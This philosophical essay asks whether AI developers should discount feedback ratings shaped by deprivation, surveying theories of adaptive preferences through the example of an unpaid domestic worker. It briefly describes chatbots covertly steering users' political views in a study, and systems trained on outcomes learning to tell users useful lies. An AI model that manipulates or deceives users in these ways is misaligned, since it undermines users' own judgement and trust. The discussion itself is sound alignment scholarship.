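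The privileged notion is the closest to discounting, since the developer decides that one state's evaluations count and another's don't, but the model gives no basis for choosing the state. Carroll and colleagues demonstrate this with Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising when she is tired, but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, although many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories. The numbers in the worker's table are ambiguous in the same way. If her employer had gone bankrupt and her wages were lost for good, they could describe a kind assistant helping her accept the loss.

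The model shows what an optimiser would do if it could change people this way, but not how easily real chatbots can. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

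Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the policy, the covert shift was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open shift was 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, and the researchers had to add an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot to raise that to 60%.

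This is evidence against the fear that an assistant will gradually change people's views on matters they seldom raise. It is less reassuring about the domestic worker, because she brings up her wages herself and every answer is about them. Her situation is closer to a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But the chatbots in the study were instructed to persuade, and the opinions were about public questions, not about what to expect from an employer. None of the chatbots had learned from ratings that teaching people to expect less would earn higher ratings.

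Premise 3 also refers to conditions, which include more than attitudes. The worker's approval would entrench her conditions only if a system trained on it recommended patience to other workers, some of them dropped complaints they would otherwise have made, and employers then found it safer to withhold wages. The first step follows from how reward models learn. The later steps are plausible, but they depend on how many workers take the advice and how many would have complained without it, which neither the model nor the experiment covers.

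### Premise 4: whether a correction would do better

Even if the first three premises are true, discounting may make a system worse. Suppose half the raters are deprived, and 80% of them prefer the patient answer, compared with 40% of the others. Overall, 60% of raters prefer it. If the developer excludes the deprived raters, that figure falls to 40%. Halving their weight instead lowers it to about 53%.

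Which figure is best depends on how many deprived workers would prefer the patient answer if nothing distorted their judgement. If distortion explains the whole gap between the groups, the right figure is 40%, which is exactly what exclusion produces. If the gap exists because deprived workers know how often complaints lead to dismissal, the right figure is 80%, and both corrections move the system further from it. Exclusion is better than doing nothing only if distortion accounts for more than three quarters of the gap. For halving the weights, the threshold is a little under 60%. It isn't possible to tell from the ratings alone which case is real.

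A defender of premise 4 therefore has to show how much of the difference is distortion, which no one has yet estimated for AI feedback. The defender also has to show that a filter can find the distorted ratings, which depends on its error rates, and that the people whose views gain weight are better judges. They may not be, because better-off raters have adapted to their own circumstances too and may never have had to fear dismissal. Critics who call discounting paternalistic believe it also wrongs people by treating them as unfit to speak for themselves. If they are right, the gain in accuracy has to be large enough to justify that wrong.

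Leaving the ratings alone is also a choice, and developers have options besides that and discounting. Kazeev and Phan propose grading advice by its results instead of by raters' satisfaction. For the worker, that might mean checking some months later whether she had been paid and still had her job. But they warn that a system trained on results alone would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating her chance of winning so that she files the claim. They therefore require the system to be honest, however good the results of lying might be.

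Results would be a better guide than ratings if the worker wants her wages and misjudges how to get them. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's own goal determine which results count. If she has given up on her wages and asks only how to keep her job, a system graded on whether she keeps it will again advise her to be patient.

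## Criteria based on how the approval was formed

A developer who wants to discount only the distorted ratings needs a way to identify them. The domestic worker's wish to give up her wages may have come from fear, habit, a false belief or long thought, and many philosophers think this history helps determine how much weight the wish deserves. They usually discuss it in terms of autonomy. A preference is autonomous, roughly, if it is the person's own, so that she directs her own life when she acts on it.

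Autonomy matters most when approval serves as a choice. If the wish to drop the claim isn't the worker's own, other people have less reason to defer to it. The wish may still be good evidence of what would benefit her, because an idea that someone else put into her head can happen to be right.

### Causes that a person cannot see

Elster's criterion is whether a preference formed through a process the person wasn't aware of, as the fox's did. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the fox lacks autonomy but argues that Elster can't explain why. Elster treated autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever remains after we remove the desires that bad mechanisms produced, which doesn't explain what makes a mechanism bad. A mechanism can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since most preferences form unconsciously. People don't decide to get hungry at noon or sleepy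 at night. A developer who discounted every unconsciously formed preference would have little feedback left.

Colburn therefore asks whether a preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. Someone can know that she wants lunch because she skipped breakfast and still want it for that reason, but the fox can't believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

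On Colburn's account, a person is autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She must be disposed to endorse her aims if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be free of influences that would stop the decision from being hers. She need not actually have reflected. In one of Colburn's examples, a woman talented at both genetics and the piano goes into cancer research without weighing one against the other. She is still autonomous, because she knew about the alternative and could have explained her choice.

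The philosopher Roger Crisp gives the clearest case for the criterion. A cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. If someone asks them why, they will praise ice cream, but an observer who knows about the advert will disregard this answer. A person's own account of why she wants something is normally part of the true explanation, but here it isn't. By the same standard, the domestic worker's preference for patience passes if she is waiting because she fears dismissal, since she can give her real reason. It fails if she has persuaded herself that money won from an employer brings bad luck, because she couldn't go on believing this once she saw that she believed it only for comfort.

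Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with such preferences. A member of the audience who learns about the advert may still want the ice cream, and the cause of her desire is a separate question from whether she has good reason for it. Colburn had already considered this case and argued that the explanation for her desire changes once she knows about the advert. Either she finds her own reasons for wanting the ice cream, or she disowns the desire and it becomes an unwelcome craving. Bruckner finds signs that Colburn would accept a further condition, that the person would reject the preference on learning where it came from. A developer who adopted this condition would have to tell people what had caused their approval and see whether they withdrew it.

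In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) extends the criterion to well-being and argues that satisfying a preference improves someone's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. If so, covertly formed approval is poor evidence of what is good for a person, as well as a doubtful exercise of choice. The claim about well-being is harder to accept, since the audience will probably enjoy the ice cream about as much as if they had thought of it themselves.

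The criterion also does little about open oppression. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't distinguish healthy character planning from the self-abnegation of people who consciously suppress their desires because their options have shrunk drastically. These people know why they want so little, so the influence on them isn't covert. Colburn can reply that freedom from covert influence is only one requirement of autonomy, but leaves open what else independence requires. Applying the criterion also requires knowing what caused a preference and whether that cause would have worked on a person who knew about it.

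### Preferences that a person endorses

Frankfurt's test is whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a preference, meaning that she wants to have it and wants it to guide her actions. A worker who is too timid to complain and despises herself for it doesn't identify with her timidity, but one who is glad to be patient identifies with her patience.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman emphasizes reflection more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that someone who reflects on a desire may commit herself to it fully, half-heartedly or not at all, and that she is autonomous when she acts on desires she has endorsed. The reflection need not be conscious and can involve feelings.

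This criterion suits people whose hardship hasn't stopped them from thinking about their lives. Friedman considers a woman who stays in an abusive relationship because of her religious or moral convictions about marriage. If these convictions are what she "really cares about", her decision is autonomous, even if she expects it to reduce her autonomy later, because she can value other things more. Friedman grants that people reflect less reliably under coercion. She regards this woman as less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy, but still autonomous enough. Many feminist philosophers like that such an account doesn't require women to hold particular values.

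But whatever shaped a preference may also have shaped the person's endorsement of it. Enoch imagines that the woman who starves herself so that her husband can overeat also wants to want this, and that no part of her objects. On Frankfurt's account she is autonomous, but Enoch thinks her lack of inner conflict shows how deeply she is oppressed.

The endorsement criterion can even favour the wrong side of an inner conflict. In an example of Friedman's that Colburn discusses, a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If endorsing a desire makes it her own, her wish to be obedient is authentic and her reluctance is not. The opposite seems more likely. A developer who followed the criterion would discount her thumbs-down on advice about being a more dutiful wife, even though that may be the most independent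 judgment she gives.

John Christman responds to such problems by looking at how the desire developed. He considers a desire authentic if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. This helps with the case of a hypnotist who implants a desire together with its endorsement, since most people would resist if they noticed. It helps less with Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has learned to tie her worth to it. Benson thinks this idea is so ingrained that she wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed herself acquiring it.

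A defender of endorsement could accept that the starving woman is autonomous but say that her situation is wrong for other reasons. The bleakest version of this reply is that she has no self left for the preference to violate. Enoch would accept that version only if no other account were available. Diana Meyers, more hopefully, treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, that oppression can damage and education can strengthen. One programme on female genital cutting invited women to imagine the lives of women from other cultures who shared their religion. What a woman endorses after exercising these skills is better evidence of her own view than what she endorsed before. Applying the criterion requires knowing what a person thinks of her own preference after reflection and, on Meyers's version, how well she can reflect.

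### The alternatives she had

The Deferential Wife's endorsement of her life would mean more if she had seriously considered another one. Rosa Terlazzo's 2016 account of adaptive preferences develops this thought. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) had argued that a theory of such preferences must respect people in two ways. It must not justify forcing them to live against their convictions, and it must not deny the value of what they prefer because it conflicts with an official list of goods. Terlazzo thought that Nussbaum's account met the first requirement but failed the second for people who reject an item on the list.

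Terlazzo's own account therefore sets conditions on the options a person had, not on which one she prefers. A preference is autonomous, and so not adaptive, if she kept it after reflection while she had valuable alternatives that were also live, meaning she could realistically imagine taking them up. The starving woman's preference fails this test if she has never been able to picture a household that shares its food equally. The domestic worker's fails if she learned not to mind unpaid wages in a district with no inspectorate, no legal aid and no other employer. It would pass if a legal-aid office opened and she considered using it but still chose not to pursue the wages.

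The requirement that the alternatives be valuable is harder to defend. Suppose a young woman chooses between two strict religious communities, the only lives she has ever found worth considering. If outsiders are right that neither offers a valuable life, her preference isn't autonomous under this requirement, however carefully she chose. That fits poorly with Terlazzo's aim of respecting people's own reasoning about what is good. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) makes a related objection to theories that define autonomy partly in terms of good social conditions. On such theories, oppressed people lack autonomy because of their conditions, whatever goes on in their minds, and so it is acceptable to treat them paternalistically.

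Terlazzo can answer that autonomy comes in degrees, so a shortage of good options reduces the deference a preference deserves without removing it. Terlazzo also stresses that the fault lies in the person's situation, not in her. This makes the judgment less insulting, but it may not comfort her much if her view still counts for less. Applying this criterion requires knowing which alternatives a person had when her preference formed, whether she could have taken them seriously, and whether they were worth having.

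### Injustice as a cause

Sometimes people lack good options through nobody's fault. Enoch, who says he is following Terlazzo, asks more specifically whether a wrong done to the person helped produce her preference.

Enoch begins by distinguishing autonomy from rationality. He thinks adaptive preferences are at least partly irrational, because people form them for the wrong kind of reason, but that they can still be people's own. He returns to the teenager who persuaded herself that she would rather be a philosopher than a composer. If she now gives you her musical instruments, you may take them, and a government that stopped you would violate her autonomy. Her new ranking is poor evidence of what composing is worth, but others should still respect her decision about the instruments.

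The verdict changes if someone wronged her, perhaps a teacher who lied to her about her talent or someone who deprived her of the chance to make music. Her gift may then lack the full force of consent, even if you are not the one who wronged her. More generally, Enoch proposes that a preference is nonautonomous if unjust conditions that violated the person's own rights or entitlements helped to cause it "in the appropriate way".

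Enoch explains the last phrase with another example, in which a kidnapper locks him for years in a room with little but a piano. Enoch comes to love playing and continues after his release. The kidnapping caused this preference, but only by putting him near a piano, and the injustice of his confinement had nothing to do with it. For a preference to be nonautonomous, its formation must be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances. Enoch admits that this doesn't make the condition fully clear.

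Autonomy on this account is a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous when the injustice behind it is more serious and when that injustice played a larger part than other causes in producing it. If some other cause would have produced the preference anyway, it may be fully autonomous. The worker's patience might be her own, for instance, if her religious upbringing alone would have made her equally patient with a fair employer. False beliefs and inner conflict can also reduce autonomy. A person can later make a nonautonomous preference her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and endorsing it, provided that injustice didn't also produce the endorsement.

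The test handles the starving woman well. Her society routinely violates her rights, and this shaped her preference, so the preference isn't autonomous even if she endorses it. In a society without such violations, a woman who gave her husband food purely out of love could have the same preference autonomously. Pettigrew makes a similar point about Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", who sacrifices herself daily and takes the leg whenever there is chicken. If a man in a fairly equal society had become that selfless through reflection, nobody would doubt his autonomy.

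The test also treats deprivation differently depending on whether injustice contributed to it. Suppose a drought ruins a farmer, and nobody has wronged him or failed in a duty to help. He learns to want little and has no mixed feelings about it. On Enoch's account, his preference may be fully autonomous. If a domestic worker learned to want equally little because employers kept cheating her, her preference would be nonautonomous. A developer who followed the test would therefore discount approval formed under deprivation only where an injustice contributed to the deprivation and shaped the approval. Applying the test requires a theory of justice. On a demanding theory, few people's preferences are fully autonomous, which Enoch finds sad but not implausible. He expects clear injustices to settle most cases.

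Enoch calls the implications for people who act on such consent "dangerous". Normally, a person's choice gives others a reason not to interfere, and often a reason to help. You may have reason to help a friend with a somewhat ill-conceived project because it is part of the life he is making for himself. Enoch thinks this reason weakens, and may disappear, if the project came from injustices against the friend. An AI system that helps the worker write a friendly letter giving up her wages is in much the same position as someone helping that friend. It has less reason to go along with her if mistreatment produced her wish to give them up.

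Enoch limits this conclusion in several ways. A lack of autonomy isn't in itself a reason to interfere, and interventions have drawbacks and often fail. It is also hard to know whether injustice shaped a given preference. A person's autonomy includes what he calls sovereignty, having the last word on her own affairs, and refusing to take her choice seriously because it is adaptive may violate that sovereignty. Someone who makes the best of bad options keeps the usual protection in full. If the worker waits only because she would lose her job if she complained, she has consented to waiting rather than being dismissed, but not to having only those two options.

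Pettigrew objects that some preferences meet Enoch's conditions and still seem autonomous. In one example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't end street attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value the collective work, and would now choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia alone. His preference adapted because oppression made the option he used to prefer unavailable, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous. In another example, a society credits men with innate wisdom and never corrects boys, but criticises girls for selfishness and cruelty. The girls grow up with sounder values than the boys because of this unjust treatment, and Pettigrew is reluctant to say that these values aren't their own.

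Enoch could reply that the activist has made the preference his own, or that his case resembles the piano case because oppression only exposed him to something worth valuing. Either reply may be right, but Enoch has no general account of which causal chains count and relies on people to recognise the deviant ones. A developer who applied the test without that judgment would discount the activist's approval of advice about organising, even though the activist knows the subject well.

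Pettigrew also suspects that the test is circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and both might come to want, within reason, the roles they get. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are autonomous, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter, which is worse than being unable to discover it.

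Enoch had tried to avoid this by requiring that the injustice be something other than the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. This works if one can identify the wrong without asking whether the victim minds. For example, withholding three months' wages is unjust even if the worker has stopped caring about them. The society of carers may contain no such independent wrong, in which case the test gives no clear answer. The test also requires knowing which injustices a person has suffered and how much they contributed to the preference in question.

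### How the pressure worked

If unjust pressure can produce both autonomous and nonautonomous preferences, something else must distinguish them. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew proposes that they differ in the mechanism that formed them, and develops the proposal through three examples.

Pettigrew considers a case in which you offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf because you always want others to have what they want. You have this desire because your family punished you whenever you sought anything for yourself. Adopting the preferences they demanded was a way to protect yourself, since you might have slipped up if you had only pretended to have them. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than if the visitor had threatened you.

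In the next example, a patient agrees to surgery that may cure or kill them. Without it, they will be too ill to work, and every film, lesson and political discussion has taught them that only productive lives have value. The patient comes to believe this and then prefers to risk the surgery. Pettigrew thinks the consent is not completely effective, and that a surgeon who relies on it doesn't act well.

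Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one under pressure from a partner and a society that penalises childless people. Raising the child changes Holt's mind. Holt used to find imaginative play dull and repetitive, but comes to see it as a way of forming a bond. Correcting the child's behaviour, which had looked authoritarian, now looks like helping someone discover who they want to be. Pettigrew compares Holt to a mother-in-law in an example by Iris Murdoch, who at first finds her son's wife unpolished but, after thinking about her carefully, finds her refreshingly simple. In both cases, paying sustained attention to what the preference is about changes it. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, even though an injustice led to it.

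The explanation is that these pressures leave people with different amounts of freedom and resources to make up their own minds. Threats of punishment leave little freedom. People deprived of information may have that freedom but lack the other ways of thinking they would need to use it. People forced into contact with something keep more of both the freedom and the resources.

This criterion gives sensible results in the cases that caused problems for Enoch's test. The activist came to value collective work by doing it, so his preference passes. The criterion also distinguishes between two domestic workers who both prefer patience to complaining. One came to dislike the idea of complaining because past employers punished any sign of it, so her preference is suspect. The other once took a complaint to the inspectorate and recovered nothing. Her preference passes because it came from attention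 to what complaining involves.

Holt's case is open to doubt, however, because several mechanisms can operate together. Holt can't undo having a child and would find regret painful, so the strain that turned the fox against the grapes could also turn Holt in favour of parenthood. Pettigrew stipulates that attention made the difference, but an outsider would have to find this out. One clue is whether the change was selective. If Holt came to love imaginative play but still hated bedtime, Holt was probably responding to the activities themselves, whereas approval of everything about parenthood would look more like self-protection.

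Attention also depends on the ideas a person brings to it. The lace makers of Narsapur worked at their craft and still accepted the traders' description of it as a spare-time activity. Pettigrew could fairly answer that they lacked the resources to see it differently, but that answer implies that long experience of something doesn't by itself make a preference autonomous.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that, because some experiences transform people, the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another. Before the birth, Holt had good reason to object to the pressure, and being a contented parent later doesn't remove that complaint. An AI system that nudged reluctant people into parenthood and then asked for ratings might receive sincere approval from many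 of them, formed by the kind of attention Pettigrew describes. Their approval would be a reason to respect their later choices, but it wouldn't show that the system had been entitled to push them. Applying Pettigrew's criterion requires knowing what pressure a person was under, what information and ideas she had, and how far experience of the thing itself changed her mind, and a rating shows little of this.

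## Criteria based on what is approved, now or in better conditions

Outsiders can rarely find out how a preference formed, but a developer can always read the answer that a rater approved. Some philosophers therefore identify troubling preferences mainly by what is preferred. On this approach, the domestic worker's preference for patience is troubling mainly because patience leaves her without three months' wages, and less because of how she came to prefer it. Others ask whether she would still prefer patience if she knew more or had better options.

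### Nussbaum's list as a threshold

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, meaning the ability to form and criticise one's own idea of a good life; affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

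Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, agrees with Sen that justice concerns what people are able to do and be, but finds his appeal to freedom too vague to be a guide. Some freedoms are trivial or harmful, and some limit others. For example, a worker's freedom to spend her wages limits her employer's freedom to keep them, and a general commitment to freedom doesn't settle which to protect. Nussbaum also wants people's basic entitlements to be partly independent of their preferences, since unjust conditions often shape preferences. She lists ten capabilities that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires, and leaves each society to specify them in more detail.

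The preferences Nussbaum distrusts include those of powerful people. She points out that many people have preferred not to grant women the functions on her list. If the employer gives a thumbs-up to a letter that delays the wages again, a developer who checks only for past deprivation will find nothing wrong with the rating, but Nussbaum's list gives the developer a reason to doubt it.

Nussbaum never defines adaptive preferences, so Terlazzo reconstructs a definition from her examples. On a broad reading, a preference is adaptive if the person who holds it fails to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. A narrower reading, which fits the examples better, also requires that unjust deprivation led to the failure. A rich hermit who sees no value in other people's company has an adaptive preference only on the broad reading.

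Both readings give more weight to what a person prefers than to how carefully she considered it. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, notes that for Nussbaum an unconsidered preference for something good can be more reliable than a considered preference for something bad. A worker's hasty thumbs-up for advice on claiming wages could therefore count for more than her thumbs-up for advice to be patient, even one she explained in three paragraphs. This makes the criterion easy to apply to quick clicks, but it gives the worker little credit for thinking the matter through.

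Nussbaum's list is also about opportunities, which she wants governments to make available without forcing anyone to use them. A worker has lost a capability if she has no way to claim her wages, but not if she could easily recover them and lets them go. This suggests using the list to assess answers instead of raters. An answer that never mentions the labour inspectorate may keep the worker from an opportunity, however much she likes the answer. An answer can avoid this by explaining the inspectorate and leaving her free to wait.

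Nussbaum's list doesn't settle every case, because she doesn't rank any capability above another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Marcus Düwell's objection that this limits the list's practical guidance on contested questions. For example, the worker's wages and her job both fall under control of her material environment. If complaining could get her the wages but lose her the job, her approval of either answer would fit the list.

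### Who decides what goes on the list

Nussbaum justifies the list mainly by testing ethical theories against firm intuitions, such as that rape damages human dignity, and arguing that the capabilities approach fits them best. Secondarily, she appeals to what people would want, but she counts only informed desires because unjust conditions may have corrupted the others.

In *Reasoning about well-being* (2006), the philosopher Alison Jaggar argues that both steps leave people in power with "final authority" over whose views deserve a hearing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. The list's defenders can dismiss people as inexperienced if their intuitions conflict with the list, and as uninformed if their desires do. Nothing in the method prompts the defenders to criticise themselves, and the people they dismiss are the most likely to notice if an item is missing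 or mistaken.

A developer could reproduce this problem. Suppose 30 of 100 raters reject an item on the list, and the developer excludes their ratings as adaptive. The remaining 70 all accept the item, so the filtered data appear to show unanimous support, but the developer has learned nothing from this agreement because the filter produced it.

In Nussbaum's defence, she calls the list tentative and has revised it. For example, she withdrew an early version's implication that a truly human life requires the use of all five senses. But Jaggar could reply that this revision shows why a list needs criticism from people whom it ranks low. Jaggar doesn't reject the capabilities themselves. She thinks discourse ethics, which justifies norms through open discussion among the people they affect, would provide a better basis for them. Kleist develops this proposal in *A Discourse Ethics Defense of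 Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory*. Applied to feedback data, the proposal would let raters whose approval conflicts with the list argue about the list before anyone uses it to discount their approval.

### Khader's three clauses

Khader also judges preferences partly by their content, but she tries to leave more of that judgment to the people concerned. Cudd's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Khader's three-clause definition of an adaptive preference.

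To count as adaptive, a preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing. This excludes most tastes, however poor the person is. In an example Begon uses, an oppressed woman who prefers pineapple to mango doesn't have an adaptive preference. The domestic worker's preference for patience meets the condition if going without the wages means she can't eat properly, but perhaps not if she has savings and expects payment next month.

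On Khader's definition, an adaptive preference must also have formed under conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing. Someone who grows up in comfort and takes up a dangerous sport may be risking her life, but her preference isn't adaptive. Nor would the employer's approval of withholding wages be adaptive if the employer has always lived well. Khader's definition is meant for helping deprived people, so a developer would need other grounds for doubting the approval of people who profit from the deprivation.

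Finally, it must be a preference that "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" if they examined it critically and had better conditions. This clause protects someone who would keep living simply even after learning about the alternatives and having access to them. But it depends on an observer's prediction, so if a developer wrongly believes that the worker would change her mind, her preference could satisfy the clause.

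Khader resists saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their conditions. The worker may have learned patience from her grandmother, tested it against her own experience and adjusted it to her employer's moods. Although she was poor throughout, her own thinking may also have shaped the preference. In a later paper that Begon quotes, Khader calls such a preference "causally related" to deprivation in the sense that it would disappear if the person had better conditions or information. A developer could test whether the preference would change in this way without reconstructing the worker's past.

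The conditions that formed a preference can differ from the conditions that sustain it. A woman who learned to save every scrap of food when she was poor may still do it long after she becomes rich. Another woman may have learned thrift from her wealthy family but keep to it now only because she has lost her money. Only the second woman's thrift would disappear if her conditions improved.

Khader also denies that adaptive preferences indicate a lack of autonomy. She thinks accounts based on how people reason would lead institutions to question preferences that are nobody else's business, and that these accounts rest on the unsupported assumption that people with adaptive preferences reflect less than everyone else. Accounts that build particular values into autonomy, in her view, encourage institutions to make people abandon their existing values wholesale. She would say instead that the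 worker reasons well enough but has a preference that is bad for her.

Cudd objects that Khader infers what people are like from how one ought to treat them. Telling a patient he is depressed may harm him, but that doesn't show he isn't depressed. Cudd also worries that if autonomy isn't the problem, people with adaptive preferences have no skills of their own to improve and must rely on outside help, which would not make them look less like victims.

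Both objections seem right about autonomy, but a developer who uses ratings only as evidence may not need to decide whether the worker's choice was autonomous. To doubt that patience is good for her, the developer needs to show that it is likely to leave her badly off, not that her choice wasn't her own. Not questioning her autonomy also avoids casting doubt on her right to decide about the wages.

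Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. An institution starts with a deliberately vague and minimal idea of flourishing, then works out with the people concerned what flourishing means in their lives, what prevents it and what help they would accept. If the worker's choice is a rational response to bad options, Khader thinks the institution should change the options rather than the preference. Cudd wouldn't call such a preference adaptive, and *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* reserves the term for psychological traits that lead people to make irrational or uninformed decisions that perpetuate their oppression.

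Khader argues that extra income doesn't empower a woman if her husband becomes more violent because she earns it. Cudd replies that refusing to count the income as a gain makes her gain depend on how he reacts, and that she needs both the money and protection. If such a woman gave a thumbs-down to an AI's advice on earning more, a developer who checked only her income would think she had misjudged her interests, while one who checked only her safety might stop offering the advice to anyone.

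Joint deliberation depends on people wanting to flourish, and Khader admits that people who don't are hard cases for her approach. Cudd suggests considering how the preference reinforces oppression and so harms others in these cases. Training adds to that concern, because a system can turn one woman's acceptance of ill-treatment into advice for thousands of people. But a developer can prevent her rating from shaping the advice others receive without trying to change her mind.

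### What is good for her and what she is owed

Begon thinks philosophers need two definitions of adaptive preferences rather than the single one they have looked for. A wellbeing-adaptive preference is a misleading guide to what would be good for the person who has it. Begon adopts Colburn's account of these preferences, which is that the person has them for a reason she couldn't accept if she knew about it. A justice-adaptive preference is a misleading guide to what other people or the state owe her. Many preferences are adaptive in only one of these senses. Begon developed the distinction to assess disabled people's testimony about their lives, but it also fits the domestic worker well.

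| Preference | Guide to her wellbeing | Guide to what she is owed |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to let the wages go because she has persuaded herself that money won from an employer brings bad luck | Poor | Poor |
| She wants to wait because she fears dismissal, but would claim if it were safe | Good | Poor |
| Having often gone unpaid, she has deliberately decided to care less about money and more about her friends | Good | Poor |
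| She thinks women like her have no claim to prompt payment, and this fits everything else she believes | Good | Poor |
| She finds opera dull, without realising that she decided this because she could never afford a ticket | Poor | No bearing, if she has other access to the arts |

"Good" here means a good guide to what would benefit her in her present circumstances. The woman who fears dismissal may be right that waiting is best for her, but her choice doesn't show that she has given up the wages voluntarily or that prompt payment doesn't matter.

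The woman who thinks she has no claim is the most doubtful entry. Begon says we have no reason to question her authority about her wellbeing, given her present preferences, although her oppression has kept her from deciding for herself what is valuable. One could object that believing oneself unworthy is bad for a person even if it fits all her other beliefs. Begon's answer is much less convincing about how the woman's life should go over twenty years than about her next decision, where a lawsuit she considers shameful might make her miserable.

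Begon also distinguishes what everyone is entitled to from whether a particular person has received it or freely turned it down. If a woman says "education is valuable, but not for people like me," her statement is useful evidence that everyone is entitled to education, but her staying away from school is poor evidence that she has had a fair chance to go.

An approval-trained AI may use the same rating for several of these purposes. A frightened worker's approval of patience is good evidence of what will help another frightened worker who asks the AI for advice, but poor evidence that late payment is acceptable when the AI drafts a policy on domestic service. Discounting the rating everywhere would make the advice worse, and giving it full weight everywhere could make the policy worse. A reward model that scores answers separately for each kind of request could learn when to discount the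 rating, but only if the feedback data include enough requests of both kinds.

The distinction matters for only some theories of justice. If justice simply consists in giving people what is best for them, the two kinds of preference always coincide. If what people are owed has nothing to do with what they want, no preference is a guide to it. Begon expects the distinction to matter for the many theories between these extremes, including Nussbaum's, in which people's views partly determine what they are owed.

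### Choices, satisfaction and stated wishes

Begon adds that a preference's reliability depends on how it is learned. People's choices and reported satisfaction can mislead about what they are owed, even when what they would prefer if things were different (their counterfactual preferences) does not. For example, a disabled person may have to choose between adapting her home and paying for leisure activities. If she adapts her home, it doesn't follow that leisure is unimportant to her, and she could easily explain that she wants both.

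The usual forms of feedback record different things:

- A comparison between two answers records a choice between the answers on offer.
- A thumbs-up or a star rating mostly records satisfaction. It can be high because an answer was kind or because she expected nothing better.
- A written comment can record a counterfactual preference, such as "I would go to the inspectorate if she couldn't sack me."

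The worker could choose the patient answer, give it five stars and write that comment without contradicting herself. A developer who saw only the choice and the stars would have strong evidence that she likes patience, but the comment shows that she likes it only as a way to keep her job.

Stated wishes aren't always more reliable. If the developer asks the worker whether she would claim her wages if her job were safe, a sincere yes is good evidence that fear explains her choice. A no is harder to interpret because it could come from loyalty, an adapted belief or fear that her employer will see her answer. Even a confident, honest answer may be wrong, since people often misjudge how they would feel in circumstances they have never experienced.

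### Would the approval survive?

Khader's last clause and Terlazzo's account use the same counterfactual test. Terlazzo, quoted by Begon, expects people to be "highly unlikely" to want their adaptive preferences if they reflected carefully in better circumstances. For a rating, the test would be whether the person would still approve of the answer if she had better information and better options. But better information and better options affect ratings differently, and a developer who combines them can end up discarding accurate feedback.

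Suppose that 100 domestic workers prefer the patient answer, and researchers could somehow learn how each would respond as her situation improved.

| Situation | Still prefer patience |
|---|---|
| As things are | 100 |
| With correct information about the inspectorate | 75 |
| With that information and protection from dismissal | 35 |
| With both, and after a year among women who claim unpaid wages | 20 |

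Twenty-five workers change their minds when they learn the facts. They had misjudged their actual situation, so a developer has good reason to correct for their mistake. Another 40 change their minds only when they are protected from dismissal. They lack that protection in the real world, so their approval of patience may be right. If the developer discounted the ratings of all 80 workers who eventually changed their minds, half of the discounted ratings would come from these 40.

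A test for choosing advice should therefore improve the worker's information but keep her actual options fixed. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an idealisation of this kind, in which a fully informed version of a person considers what she would want her actual self to want in her actual situation. The informed worker might know that complaints often succeed and still advise her real self to wait until she has found another job. Improving her options would show what change in the world she would welcome, which is a different question. If 40 workers would complain once they had protection, that strongly supports protecting them but only weakly supports telling them to complain now.

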